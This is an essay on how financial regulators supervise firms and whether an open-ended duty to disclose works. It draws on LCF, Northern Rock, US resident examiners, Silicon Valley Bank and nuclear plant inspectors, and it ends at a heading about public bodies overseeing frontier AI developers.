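London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds worth over £237 million, paying up to 8%, to 11,625 members of the public, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling of the Regulation* (2021). LCF told them it would lend the money to small and medium-sized companies. The FCA ordered LCF to withdraw its promotional material in December 2018, and LCF went into administration on 30 January 2019, according to the FCA's *Independent investigation into London Capital & Finance* page. In 2024 the High Court found that LCF had been a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

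The FCA authorised LCF in 2016 and placed it in the flexible portfolio, so the firm had no named supervisor. Its authorisation did not cover the bonds, because a company does not usually need permission to issue its own debt. But Principle 11 extends to a firm's unregulated business, so LCF still had to be open with the FCA about the bonds.

Other people warned the FCA about LCF. Neil Liversidge, an independent financial adviser, wrote to it in 2015, and members of the public rang its contact centre with their suspicions. FCA staff had also found that LCF repeatedly broke the rules on advertising. Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, investigated why none of this led to action sooner. She found in her *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation* (2020) that the FCA had handled the information badly and had not looked at the business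 as a whole. Call handlers tended to treat LCF's bonds as outside the FCA's remit, so they did not pass on serious allegations, and some reassured the callers. Other staff dealt with the advertising breaches one at a time. Those who could have examined LCF's finances had not been trained to recognise signs of fraud.

LCF's former auditor, PwC, came to suspect fraud while auditing its 2016 accounts. PwC had a legal duty to tell the FCA but did not. The FCA fined it £15 million in 2024, more than five years after LCF collapsed.

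In a passage reproduced by the blog Bond Review, Gloster thought it at least possible that LCF would have taken in less money without the FCA's failures. The FCA accepted all nine of her recommendations to it. Bailey, who ran the FCA from 2016 to 2020, apologised to the bondholders in his *Statement from Governor Andrew Bailey on Dame Elizabeth Gloster’s Report* (2020). He said it had been clear when he was asked to lead the FCA that the supervision of many of its 60,000 firms needed substantial reform, and that the changes had come too late for the bondholders.

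A named supervisor might well have helped, because Liversidge's letter, the calls and the advertising breaches could all have gone to one person, who would have had a better chance of seeing the pattern. But most of Gloster's recommendations did not require a named supervisor for every firm. She wanted call handlers to refer allegations of fraud even when they concerned unregulated business, and staff to consider each firm's activities as a whole. A regulator can do both if it keeps good records and has a sector team that reads them.

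A supervisor probably wouldn't have made LCF more candid. Telling the FCA the truth would have ended the business, so in the model's terms LCF stood to lose far more by telling than from any likely penalty for silence. The case is therefore a reason to make somebody responsible for noticing trouble at each firm, but it provides little evidence about whether an honest but uncertain firm needs a supervisor to interpret the duty.

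### How much these firms report

The best published figures on that question cover operational incidents, such as cyber-attacks and failed changes to computer systems. Firms reported 5,351 of them to the FCA between 2018 and 2023. Only about 1,000 of roughly 41,500 firms, or 2.4%, reported any. More than a fifth of the reports arrived over 11 days after the incident began. The FCA suspects that firms fail to report some incidents but says it cannot tell how many.

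In an FCA survey for a 2019 consultation, 87 of the 306 firms that answered (28%) had suffered at least one incident with a measurable cost in the previous five years. If the same share held for all 41,500 firms, nearly 12,000 would have had one. It probably doesn't, because the incidents that firms itemised cost about £0.77 million each on average, which suggests that the respondents were fairly large. An incident can also cost money without being worth reporting. The FCA gives the example of a financial adviser who works alone and misses some appointments because of a power cut, and who need not report it. Even so, these differences may not account for all of the large gap between 28% and 2.4%.

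Some firms report without a named supervisor. Even if the 60 to 70 most closely supervised firms were all among the 1,000, over 900 others also reported something. Some of those will have had a contact at the PRA, but the FCA's data include incidents at firms that it regulates alone. This counts against the strongest form of the claim, that firms ignore the duty unless a supervisor is watching. However, customers notice when a website stops working, so a firm gains little by hiding it. The figures are much weaker evidence of whether firms report problems that only they can see.

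The FCA partly blamed poor reporting on its own rules, which it said were not detailed enough. Some firms had told it that they did not know how or when to report. It considered improving only the guidance, but decided that this might not fix the late and missing reports. The FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026) sets out new rules that will apply from 18 March 2027. They define an incident, set thresholds for reporting it, and provide a standard form. According to the law firm TLT, the form has 16 fields for smaller firms. Near misses will still come under Principle 11.

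When firms reported too little, the FCA wrote a clearer listed trigger for reporting and did not propose to give them all supervisors. That supports the rival explanation, that firms report because of deterrence and clear instructions. But the FCA declined in its consultation to set figures for the thresholds, because no single set would suit such different firms, and this limits how clear the instructions can be. A named supervisor can set a figure for one firm, as the PRA did when it set 91 days for Standard Chartered.

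### Guidance that works, or a ground for punishment

For matters that published guidance covers, it is reasonable to conclude that firms can meet the duty without a relationship with a supervisor. The mortgage broker with the software fault, for example, can work out what to do. The FCA seems to have some confidence that guidance is enough. In *Modernising the Redress System* (2025), the consultation that led to the June 2026 thresholds, it said it would judge success partly by whether firms told it about material issues.

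A less generous view is that, for small firms, the duty mainly lets the FCA punish silence after it has discovered the problem by other means. This view fits matters that no guidance anticipates, which firms have the least reason to report. The threat of punishment may still persuade some firms to report them, but there is no good evidence that the duty has this effect at firms without a supervisor. If it does not, supervisors make the duty more effective where it is most important, even though firms can comply with much of it without them.

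Better data could settle this. The FCA would need to count notifications under Principle 11 according to whether the firm had a named contact and whether the guidance covered the matter. Raw totals would be misleading because larger firms have more to report. The FCA would also need to check whether firms had already reported problems that came to light in other ways. Whistleblowers' reports could supply part of that sample. The FCA received 1,375 of them in 2025/26, containing 4,375 allegations, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26*. It could check whether the firm had reported the matter first for each allegation that proved correct.

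Failures at shared suppliers would allow a neater comparison between firms with and without a named supervisor, because one failure can affect many firms at once. In 2023, firms notified the FCA of 216 incidents caused by cyber-attacks, 106 of which involved an attack on a third-party provider. After such an attack, the FCA could find out which of the provider's clients had suffered serious disruption, then compare how many in each group reported it and how quickly.

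If the 720 firms that lost their named supervisors then reported fewer unlisted matters than similar firms whose supervision had not changed, the relationship with a supervisor probably mattered. A relative rise in such reports from the firms now gaining a dedicated contact would suggest the same. Nobody appears to have published either comparison. For operational incidents, the FCA would do best to collect the figures before March 2027, because new rules will then change what every firm reports, and the FCA expects small firms to report fewer incidents under them.

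## Northern Rock, 2005 to 2007

Northern Rock falls between the closely supervised banks and the firms with no supervisor. By the end of 2006 it was the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It had an open-ended duty under Principle 11 to inform the FSA, and it had named supervisors there, but those supervisors hardly ever met its managers in the two and a half years before its collapse.

The best account of that relationship comes from the internal auditors of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), who reviewed the period from January 2005 to August 2007. The FSA published a summary of their report on 26 March 2008.

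### How the bank ran short of money

A mortgage lender pays out the whole loan on the first day and gets it back over perhaps 25 years, so it needs funding in the meantime. Lenders traditionally used savers' deposits, but Northern Rock relied far more on investors. At the end of 2006, about 40% of its funding came from securitisation, in which a lender bundles mortgages and sells bonds repaid from the homeowners' payments. Another 24% was wholesale borrowing, mainly from other financial institutions, and 6% came from covered bonds, which are secured on mortgages but remain the lender's own debt. Savers supplied only about 12% of the money for that year's rapid growth.

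This works as long as investors keep renewing their loans. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender has £100 billion of mortgages and funds £24 billion of them with three-month loans. It has to replace about £8 billion of borrowing every month. If investors refuse for one month, it must find £8 billion in cash. It cannot ask homeowners to repay early, so it can fail even if every homeowner is paying on time.

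In August 2007, losses on American home loans made investors wary of mortgage bonds and of banks that depended on them, such as Northern Rock. By September the bank needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and savers rushed to withdraw their money between Friday 14 and Monday 17 September. According to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008), this was the first run on a UK bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The run stopped only after the government guaranteed the deposits. The Treasury then looked for a private buyer, but according to the National Audit Office (2009), the final two proposals would have put large sums of public money at risk, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

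### Eight meetings in 31 months

The FSA called its routine contact with a large firm "close and continuous" supervision. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), an article on the auditors' findings, reports that the FSA held eight such meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Two of the eight were telephone calls, and five took place on a single day, which *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) gives as 30 April 2007. Supervisors therefore seem to have met the bank's managers in person on only two days in 31 months, apart from any meetings that led up to a full assessment in February 2006.

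Moore gives an average of 43 meetings for the five largest retail banks. His wording leaves unclear whether that covers the whole period or only 2007, but either way Northern Rock had less than a fifth as many. Some gap was reasonable because the other banks were bigger. But the FSA classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm too, and the FSA's auditors found that line managers' involvement fell below the standard they would expect for such a firm.

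Responsibility for the bank also moved between teams at the FSA. Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurance groups was responsible for it. The bank then moved to a team whose only other firm was an insurer, and it joined other banks only in February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn, and none of them met its senior management during the period, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). However, the manager and lead associate stayed the same, so the bank always had assigned officials who had known it for some time.

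At the February 2006 assessment, the supervisory team proposed carrying out the next one in two years, but FSA managers extended the gap to three. The team gave the panel that assessed the bank no developed financial analysis, and FSA procedures did not require any. The auditors thought such analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and dependence on the markets. The FSA's chairman and chief executive later admitted to MPs that some aspects of its supervision of the bank had been inadequate, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*.

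Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, a written set of actions to deal with the problems the FSA had identified at a firm.

The auditors could not fully reconstruct what the FSA and the bank had discussed. FSA staff had made no formal records of key meetings before the 2006 assessment. The auditors found agendas for the five meetings on 30 April 2007, but a typed record of only part of one. The team had also failed to enter the bank's growing risks in the FSA's database, where they might have prompted senior staff to ask questions.

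The auditors found that the team did not properly understand "close and continuous" supervision, which was supposed to include regularly reassessing the bank's risks. The team was also short of time because the FSA had cut 20 staff in four years from the department that oversaw big banks, and the remaining staff were busy with several large takeovers.

### What the bank had to go on

The lack of a written programme probably weakened the duty more than anything else did. Northern Rock was in much the same position as Birling, the invented bank whose supervisors had never mentioned dollars. When the FSA later fined Prudential, it argued that continuous contact between regulator and firm gave the duty to disclose some of its meaning. By that reasoning, the duty can have meant little to Northern Rock beyond what was obvious or in published guidance. If the bank concluded anything from a three-year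 gap between assessments, it was probably that the FSA was not very worried.

Northern Rock's managers could inform the regulator by telephoning an official they knew. But supervisors met them too seldom to have much chance of finding anything the managers wanted to hide. The bank also dealt with its supervisors too rarely to learn whether candour would earn it better treatment.

### Whether the bank kept anything back

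Northern Rock disclosed its funding model in its accounts, and investors were buying the bonds. The FSA also knew about the model, at least in outline. One of the auditors' main criticisms was that the team had not followed up rigorously with managers on how changing markets left the business vulnerable. The FSA admitted there had been clear warning signals, according to *FSA blasted over Northern Rock "failure"*, a news report on the MPs' findings. The MPs concluded that the FSA had tried to engage more closely with the bank but had failed to make its board act. An open-ended duty could have added little, because the FSA already had the basic facts and needed to analyse them and press the bank about them.

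It is less clear whether the bank held back anything more specific about its funding, such as an internal forecast of how long its cash would last. The auditors were examining the FSA's conduct, and the findings that Moore, Pollock and The CFO relate don't include any failure by the bank to disclose something it should have, or a conclusion that it was fully open. The missing records would have made it hard to establish either. If a manager mentioned a worry about funding on 30 April 2007, there may be no record of it.

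Northern Rock concealed the state of some of its loans. From 2005, when the bank had a court order to take possession of a defaulting borrower's home but had not yet done so, its debt management unit left the loan out of both its arrears figures and its possession figures. Staff felt under pressure to keep reported arrears at half the industry average. By January 2007 the figures omitted 1,917 loans, which would have raised arrears from 0.42% to 0.68% of the loan book. The FSA used the incorrect figures to judge the quality of the bank's loans, according to its final notice to David Baker, the bank's deputy chief executive.

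Baker learned of the omission in December 2006. He and David Jones, the incoming finance director, agreed to clear the backlog over six months without correcting the figures in the meantime. Baker did not tell the chief executive or the risk committee, because he thought the bank would probably dismiss an employee over it, which he considered too harsh. On 24 January he told market analysts that arrears were less than half the industry average. When the bank published its half-year results in July, 828 loans were still missing.

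In 2010 the FSA fined Baker £504,000 and Jones £320,000, and banned both from regulated work. It also fined Richard Barclay, the director in charge of the unit, £140,000.

It seems a regulator would reasonably expect to hear about a known error in figures it uses, much like Standard Chartered's overstated dollar position. But the FSA did not rule on that. It punished Baker and Jones for a lack of integrity and Barclay for poor management and controls. The missing loans also did not cause the bank to run out of cash. Including them would have raised reported arrears but left them below the industry average of 0.89%. The true figure was probably higher still, because staff had also improperly taken other loans out of arrears, but the FSA could not work out how many.

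### What closer supervision might have found

Supervisors had at least two chances to discover the missing loans. The 2006 assessment had listed the previous finance director's approaching retirement among a handful of issues that needed close attention. Jones took over the post on 1 February 2007, about three weeks after he learned of the omission, and a supervisor following up that issue would probably have met him soon afterwards. Then in July 2007, according to the FSA's notice to Barclay, the bank's internal auditors reported weak controls over how staff added missed payments to a loan and removed it from the arrears figures. Anyone at the FSA who read that report would have had good reason to ask about arrears. But Baker had already misled analysts, so he might have misled a supervisor too.

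Closer supervision of Northern Rock's funding would have helped only if supervisors had asked how long the bank could last if nobody lent to it. The FSA's chairman admitted that its stress tests had left out a general crisis in credit markets, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*, a trade press report. The FSA had also assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis. Supervisors who shared those assumptions might not have asked the question even if they had met the bank every week.

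The FSA said that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) gives the argument some support. RBS was almost certainly one of the five banks that averaged 43 meetings, and the government still had to rescue it in October 2008. The FSA's *FSA Internal Audit review of LIBOR Management Response* (2013) acknowledges major regulatory failure in both cases.

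Northern Rock's case suggests that a bank can have a named supervisor and still receive almost no firm-specific expectations. The number of named supervisors is therefore a poor measure of how close the supervisory relationship is. Better measures are how often officials meet the firm, what they have told it in writing and whether they check. But one failure cannot establish that more contact would have brought more disclosure. The weakness that brought the bank down was already visible. More contact might not have revealed the missing loans either, since Standard Chartered's staff also kept quiet about a wrong number while meeting supervisors every fortnight.

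### What the FSA changed

The auditors made seven recommendations. According to Pollock, the main ones included more staff with the right skills, a yearly review of every high-impact firm, and checks every six months that supervisors were doing their jobs. The FSA planned to recruit 100 extra staff within a year and began a "supervisory enhancement programme". Its board still preferred to regulate through broad principles, and repeated that firms' boards and managers had the primary responsibility. The FSA therefore tried to repair its supervisory relationship with firms and left the open-ended duty as it was. When firms later reported operational incidents poorly, the FCA instead wrote a clearer rule.

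By the end of the programme, the FSA had set a minimum schedule of contact with high-impact firms, which it called "compulsory and irreducible". According to Compliance Monitor's *Enhanced supervision now business as usual*, each year supervisors would meet a firm's senior managers to discuss its strategy, and separately meet its external auditors. Supporting documents would include the firm's board reports and the auditors' letter to its management. A fixed minimum makes it harder for busy officials to let contact lapse, as they had at Northern Rock, and the documents let them check managers' answers. In March 2026, however, the PRA began moving its largest banks from a yearly review to a two-year cycle, the interval that Northern Rock's supervisors had proposed in 2006.

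The FSA also had trouble using what banks did tell it. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate based on banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow, and during the crisis some banks submitted estimates that were too low, to avoid looking weak. Barclays telephoned the FSA in March and April 2008, and the FSA's internal auditors later judged those two calls the clearest sign it had received that a particular bank was doing this. The FSA accepted in 2013 that it had handled such information too narrowly, partly because it was focused on the crisis and partly because submitting the rates was not then a regulated activity. The auditors had found 97,000 FSA records that mentioned LIBOR or similar rates, and judged that only 26 referred directly to actual or potential false submissions, so officials could easily have missed even a fairly frank disclosure.

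## Resident examiners in US banks

Northern Rock's named supervisors hardly ever met its managers. The largest US banks are supervised much more closely. Each has a team of officials assigned to it, and for many years most of those officials had desks in the bank's own offices. But US banking law has no general rule like Principle 11, so the US is a good place to see whether a supervisory relationship can replace an open-ended duty.

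### What US banks have to report

Two federal agencies share supervision of most large US banking groups. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the parent, known as a bank holding company, through 12 regional Reserve Banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises any bank in the group that has a national charter.

A US bank's broadest duty is to answer examiners' questions. Examiners can request any report or data the bank produces, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), an account of the New York Fed's supervision by its own economists and officials. The news organisation ProPublica notes that the bank must by law provide what the New York Fed asks for. Lying to examiners or corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime.

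For matters that examiners have not asked about, US banks mostly have listed triggers. A bank must, for example, notify:

- its main federal regulator, within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to;
- the Treasury's financial crimes unit, normally within 30 days, of suspected crimes above certain amounts;
- its regulator, within 15 days, of an event that may have moved it into a lower category of capital strength.

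Banks also file detailed financial reports every quarter. Some of the triggers require judgement, about what counts as a material disruption for example, but each is tied to a defined type of event.

In the US, Ashdown, the invented bank that had counted $2 billion of its clients' collateral as its own cash, could face penalties for leaving a false figure in a report it had filed. But unlike in the UK, no general rule would make it mention the investigation while its analysts were still working out whether the figure was wrong. To find out, its examiners would have to ask or notice the problem in the bank's internal reports.

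### The Fed's dedicated teams

They are well placed to do both. In early 2016 the Fed classed 16 firms as its largest and most complex, and the New York Fed supervised 12 of them. In 2014 its teams for these firms averaged the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, ranging from 8 to 21. Another 2 to 18 specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, covered each firm, bringing the average to about 20 people.

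A senior officer leads each team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Other members follow the bank's finances, its main businesses or its internal organisation, and each regularly meets the executives in charge of that area. Some meetings have a set agenda, while others are open-ended so that managers can raise whatever they think is important. Examiners may also ask several managers the same question and compare the answers.

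Between meetings, resident examiners read the bank's reports, especially those written for its board and senior managers, and they have access to its internal reporting systems. There is so much material that they mainly look for changes. In 2014, routine monitoring and work that fitted no other category together took up about 60% of staff time on these firms, while formal examinations of a single firm took 13%.

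When examiners find a weakness, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix it within a set time. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 of these to its largest firms and another 160 that were more urgent, an average of roughly 125 per firm. Like the PRA's letters, these demands set expectations for a specific firm, but they deal more with what the bank must fix than with what it must report. The team does not show the bank its supervisory plan for the year, so managers have to guess what examiners will look at next.

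In the earlier model of disclosure, teams like these raise p, the chance that someone discovers the bank's silence. However, a US bank that keeps quiet about an unlisted matter has usually broken no reporting rule. It does risk annoying its supervisors, who can cause it considerable trouble. For instance, a low supervisory rating can restrict a bank's mergers and new branches.

### JPMorgan and the London trades

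The OCC also keeps examiners in the largest national banks year-round. In June 2012 its head told the Senate that the agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, where the New York Fed also had a team. By then JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was losing heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The losses eventually reached about $6.2 billion.

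A Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio's performance out of routine reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not investigated when the office repeatedly exceeded its risk limits. The New York Fed's examiners complained that they were being blocked from doing their jobs, and some asked for transfers, according to ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan*.

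The traders worked in London, so JPMorgan was also subject to the UK's open-ended duty. In September 2013 the FCA fined it £137.6 million, partly for breaching Principle 11. US agencies fined it $700 million over the same affair, mainly for weak controls and misstated accounts. Neither the resident examiners nor the open-ended duty had got the bank to inform regulators in time, and the US agencies could punish it heavily without such a duty. This gives some support to the view that a regulator with enough access and power doesn't need the duty. But the access had not worked, because nobody followed up the missing figures.

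### Whether attention changes what banks do

Economists have tried to determine whether closer supervision changes how banks behave. They cannot simply compare closely supervised banks with the rest, because supervisors spend the most time on banks that are large or in trouble.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got round this by using the Fed's district boundaries, which follow the banking map of 1913. Banks have since grown very unevenly across the districts. At the end of 2014 the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would be among the most important that the St Louis Fed supervises, but the New York Fed has many bigger ones to supervise.

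Hirtle and her co-authors first checked that a bank's size rank within its district affects how much attention supervisors give it. Using supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014, they compared the hours spent on each bank with the hours predicted from its size, complexity, performance and supervisory rating. The five largest banks in a district, plus any close in size to the fifth, received more than twice the predicted hours.

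They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks had 15–25% fewer non-performing loans relative to their lending, and their earnings were more stable. The researchers estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours goes with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which reduces the risk of default about as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The closely watched banks did not grow significantly more slowly or make lower profits.

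The comparison excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank resembles them, so the results come from banks below the size that gets a full resident team. Hirtle and colleagues also could not observe what supervisors did with the extra hours or how skilled they were. One possibility they suggest is that supervisors give risk managers more influence inside the bank. That might also help with disclosure, since Standard Chartered's senior managers did not hear about its error until after the PRA did.

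A sudden loss of supervisors gives more direct evidence. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) studied savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and traditionally lent to home buyers. A regional Federal Home Loan Bank supervised the thrifts in each district. In September 1983, the bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. It gave staff only a few months' notice and offered little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned.

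Only two field supervisors made the move. They split a district of nearly 500 thrifts between them, whereas later in the decade a supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts. The number of examinations, which a separate staff carried out, also fell and did not recover until 1986. Federally chartered thrifts in the district were under the same rules as those elsewhere in the country on what they could own and how much capital they needed.

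The thrifts responded by taking more risk. Commercial property loans, loans to developers and similar investments made up about 7.5% of their assets before the move. This share then rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at thrifts in other districts, and by the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points. In early 1986 other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week round of examinations, and the gap stopped growing.

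An increase of 5 points was dangerous because thrifts had so little capital to absorb losses. On a strict measure that counts only tangible assets, the average thrift with $100 million of assets had less than $1 million of capital. An extra $5 million of risky loans could wipe that out if the thrift lost a fifth of their value.

Kandrac and Schlusche tested whether the Texas property boom, which rose and fell with the price of oil, could explain the increase in risk instead. Thrifts in Texas did not increase their risk more than others in the district. Thrifts in Arkansas took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though neither state produced much oil. The strongest evidence against the oil explanation is that commercial banks in the same district, which had other supervisors, showed no such increase. The later journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on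 Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reports that the affected thrifts grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

Resolving the thrifts that then failed in the district also cost about 30% more of their assets than elsewhere, after allowing for other differences. One reason is that the short-staffed authorities let insolvent thrifts stay open longer.

Other researchers have found similar effects. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that after a US regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than comparable banks. Shin, in *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, found that when examiners stopped visiting banks during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks far from their supervisor's field office increased their risk. Hirtle and Kovner (2020)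 reviewed the research in *Bank Supervision* and concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, though researchers agree less about its costs.

There is good evidence that banks behave differently when officials pay attention to them, but none of these researchers measured whether banks also disclose more. A thrift that moves into risky lending when its supervisors leave may well become less frank too, but that is an inference. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) comes closest to direct evidence. It found that stricter supervision during the 2008 financial crisis made banks recognise more of their losses. Recognising a loss means admitting bad news in the accounts, though usually about loans the bank's examiners can already see.

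### Deference at the New York Fed

Close contact can also make officials reluctant to challenge a bank. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to report on why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim had free access to staff because Dudley meant to keep the report secret. A commission of inquiry released it in 2011.

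Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. Some staff thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. He recommended hiring people who would ask awkward questions, and judging staff partly on their willingness to speak up.

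Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in compliance, looked like that kind of recruit. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011, placed her inside Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one recording, her boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to persuade her to drop her conclusion that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest.

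The recordings also cover a deal that Goldman disclosed voluntarily. Banco Santander, a Spanish bank, needed to show regulators that it had enough capital. It arranged to pay Goldman a fee to hold some shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a few years. Michael Silva, the head of the Fed's team, put the fee at $40 million. Goldman emailed the team about the deal on the afternoon of Friday 6 January 2012, and the deal closed that Sunday.

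Silva thought the deal was legal but would make Santander look healthier than it was. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed about the deal and obtain its "no objection". At a meeting, a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's benefit, and the Fed officials did not press the point. Afterwards one examiner worried that they might "discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things in the future".

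The examiner's worry is consistent with supervisors rewarding candour over repeated dealings. Goldman had volunteered something, and a hostile reaction might have led it to disclose less in future. But an official who always reasons this way will never act on what a bank discloses, and the bank will learn that it can get approval for almost anything by mentioning it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a supervisor is being tactful or has been captured by the bank.

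An open-ended duty might have helped a little here. The FCA expects firms to raise relevant matters before they commit themselves, so a UK supervisor could have objected to a Friday email about a deal closing on Sunday, whereas Silva could only complain. He told his team that Goldman's executives had apologised for the way the Fed found out and would think twice next time.

Segarra's recordings come from one team and one unhappy employee, and the New York Fed denies that it dismissed her for her findings. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right. But Beim had interviewed dozens of staff in 2009 and described much the same habits, which makes the recordings more credible.

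### Remedies and their costs

The Fed requires the head of each team to move to another firm at least every five years, and the New York Fed applies the limit to the whole team. In practice, the heads have moved after 2.3 years on average. Since 2005, federal law has barred senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency.

The New York Fed has also moved its teams out of the banks. Staff assigned to the largest firms spent about 90% of their hours on site in the ten years before 2014, but only about 55% in 2014. The New York Fed then began relocating them permanently to its own offices, hoping that they would be more independent there and share more with each other. About half of each team's work now covers several banks, which lets examiners compare the banks' answers.

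Each remedy makes the relationship less useful. An official who leaves after two years has barely learned how the bank works, and a manager who earned one supervisor's trust has to start again with the next. Shin's results suggest that remote examiners miss things. Haselmann, Singla and Vig found a similar trade-off. Local supervisors gave larger banks preferential treatment, while the central supervisor treated banks more equally but knew less about them.

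Several layers of officials review a team's important findings internally before they reach the bank, which makes it harder for a captured team to go easy on the bank. But Beim partly blamed layers of review for watering findings down. The PRA relies on a similar check when outsiders challenge a team's conclusions at its summary meetings. It would be useful to know how often these challenges make the conclusions tougher.

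### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors may also know about a problem and fail to deal with it. Silicon Valley Bank in California tripled in size to over $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, as technology companies deposited their cash. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

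On 28 April 2023, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk as early as 2020 but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade its rating when it collapsed.

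Barr blamed the bank's board and managers first. But he also found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and that, when they did identify problems, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Supervisory staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

As at Northern Rock, an open-ended duty would have added little, because supervisors already had the important facts. This may be usual, since Correia and colleagues found that US supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. The slow follow-up was not unusual either. Matters requiring attention that the New York Fed issued from 2011 and had closed by late 2014 stayed open for 1.4 years on average. If a bank triples in size in two years, its supervisors' concerns can be out of date before it has dealt with them.

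### Cuts and narrower findings since 2025

Barr wanted supervisors to act faster and more forcefully. Michelle Bowman, who took over his role in June 2025, has sought to narrow what they do. In instructions published in November 2025, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on risks that could materially damage a bank's finances and to spend less effort on its procedures and paperwork. It also told them to rely more on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem. In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had proposed similar limits on matters requiring attention.

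There is a reasonable case for issuing fewer findings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, but examiners had issued none on interest-rate risk, a major cause of the failure, until about four months before. They may have been spending too much time on lesser matters. But every finding also sets an expectation for a particular bank, so a bank that receives fewer findings learns less about what its supervisors care about. A UK bank in that position would still have to work out what the PRA would want to know, whereas a US bank can usually wait until it is asked.

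In October 2025 the Fed announced that it would also shrink its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30%, from nearly 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026. The teams assigned to individual banks work for the Reserve Banks, so they do not lose members directly. The cut is also far smaller than the one in Little Rock, where three-quarters of the division left within months, so Little Rock's results are a poor guide to what will happen. Any effect on banks may first appear as slower decisions, because officials in Washington help review the most serious findings.

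### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has resident inspectors with offices at every nuclear power plant, and it imposes both types of reporting duty. Operators must report a list of events, the most urgent within an hour. They also have a residual duty to report within two working days any other information they have identified as having significant implications for public safety. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. Acid deposits had been building up for years, and NRC staff at the plant had known of some of them without recognising their importance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal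 agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion but had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information. In 2006 the plant's operator agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for making false statements to the NRC about its inspections of the lid. Unlike Principle 11, the residual duty covers only information the operator has itself identified as significant, so an operator that does not look closely at a leak may have nothing to report.

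## Public bodies that deal with frontier AI developers today

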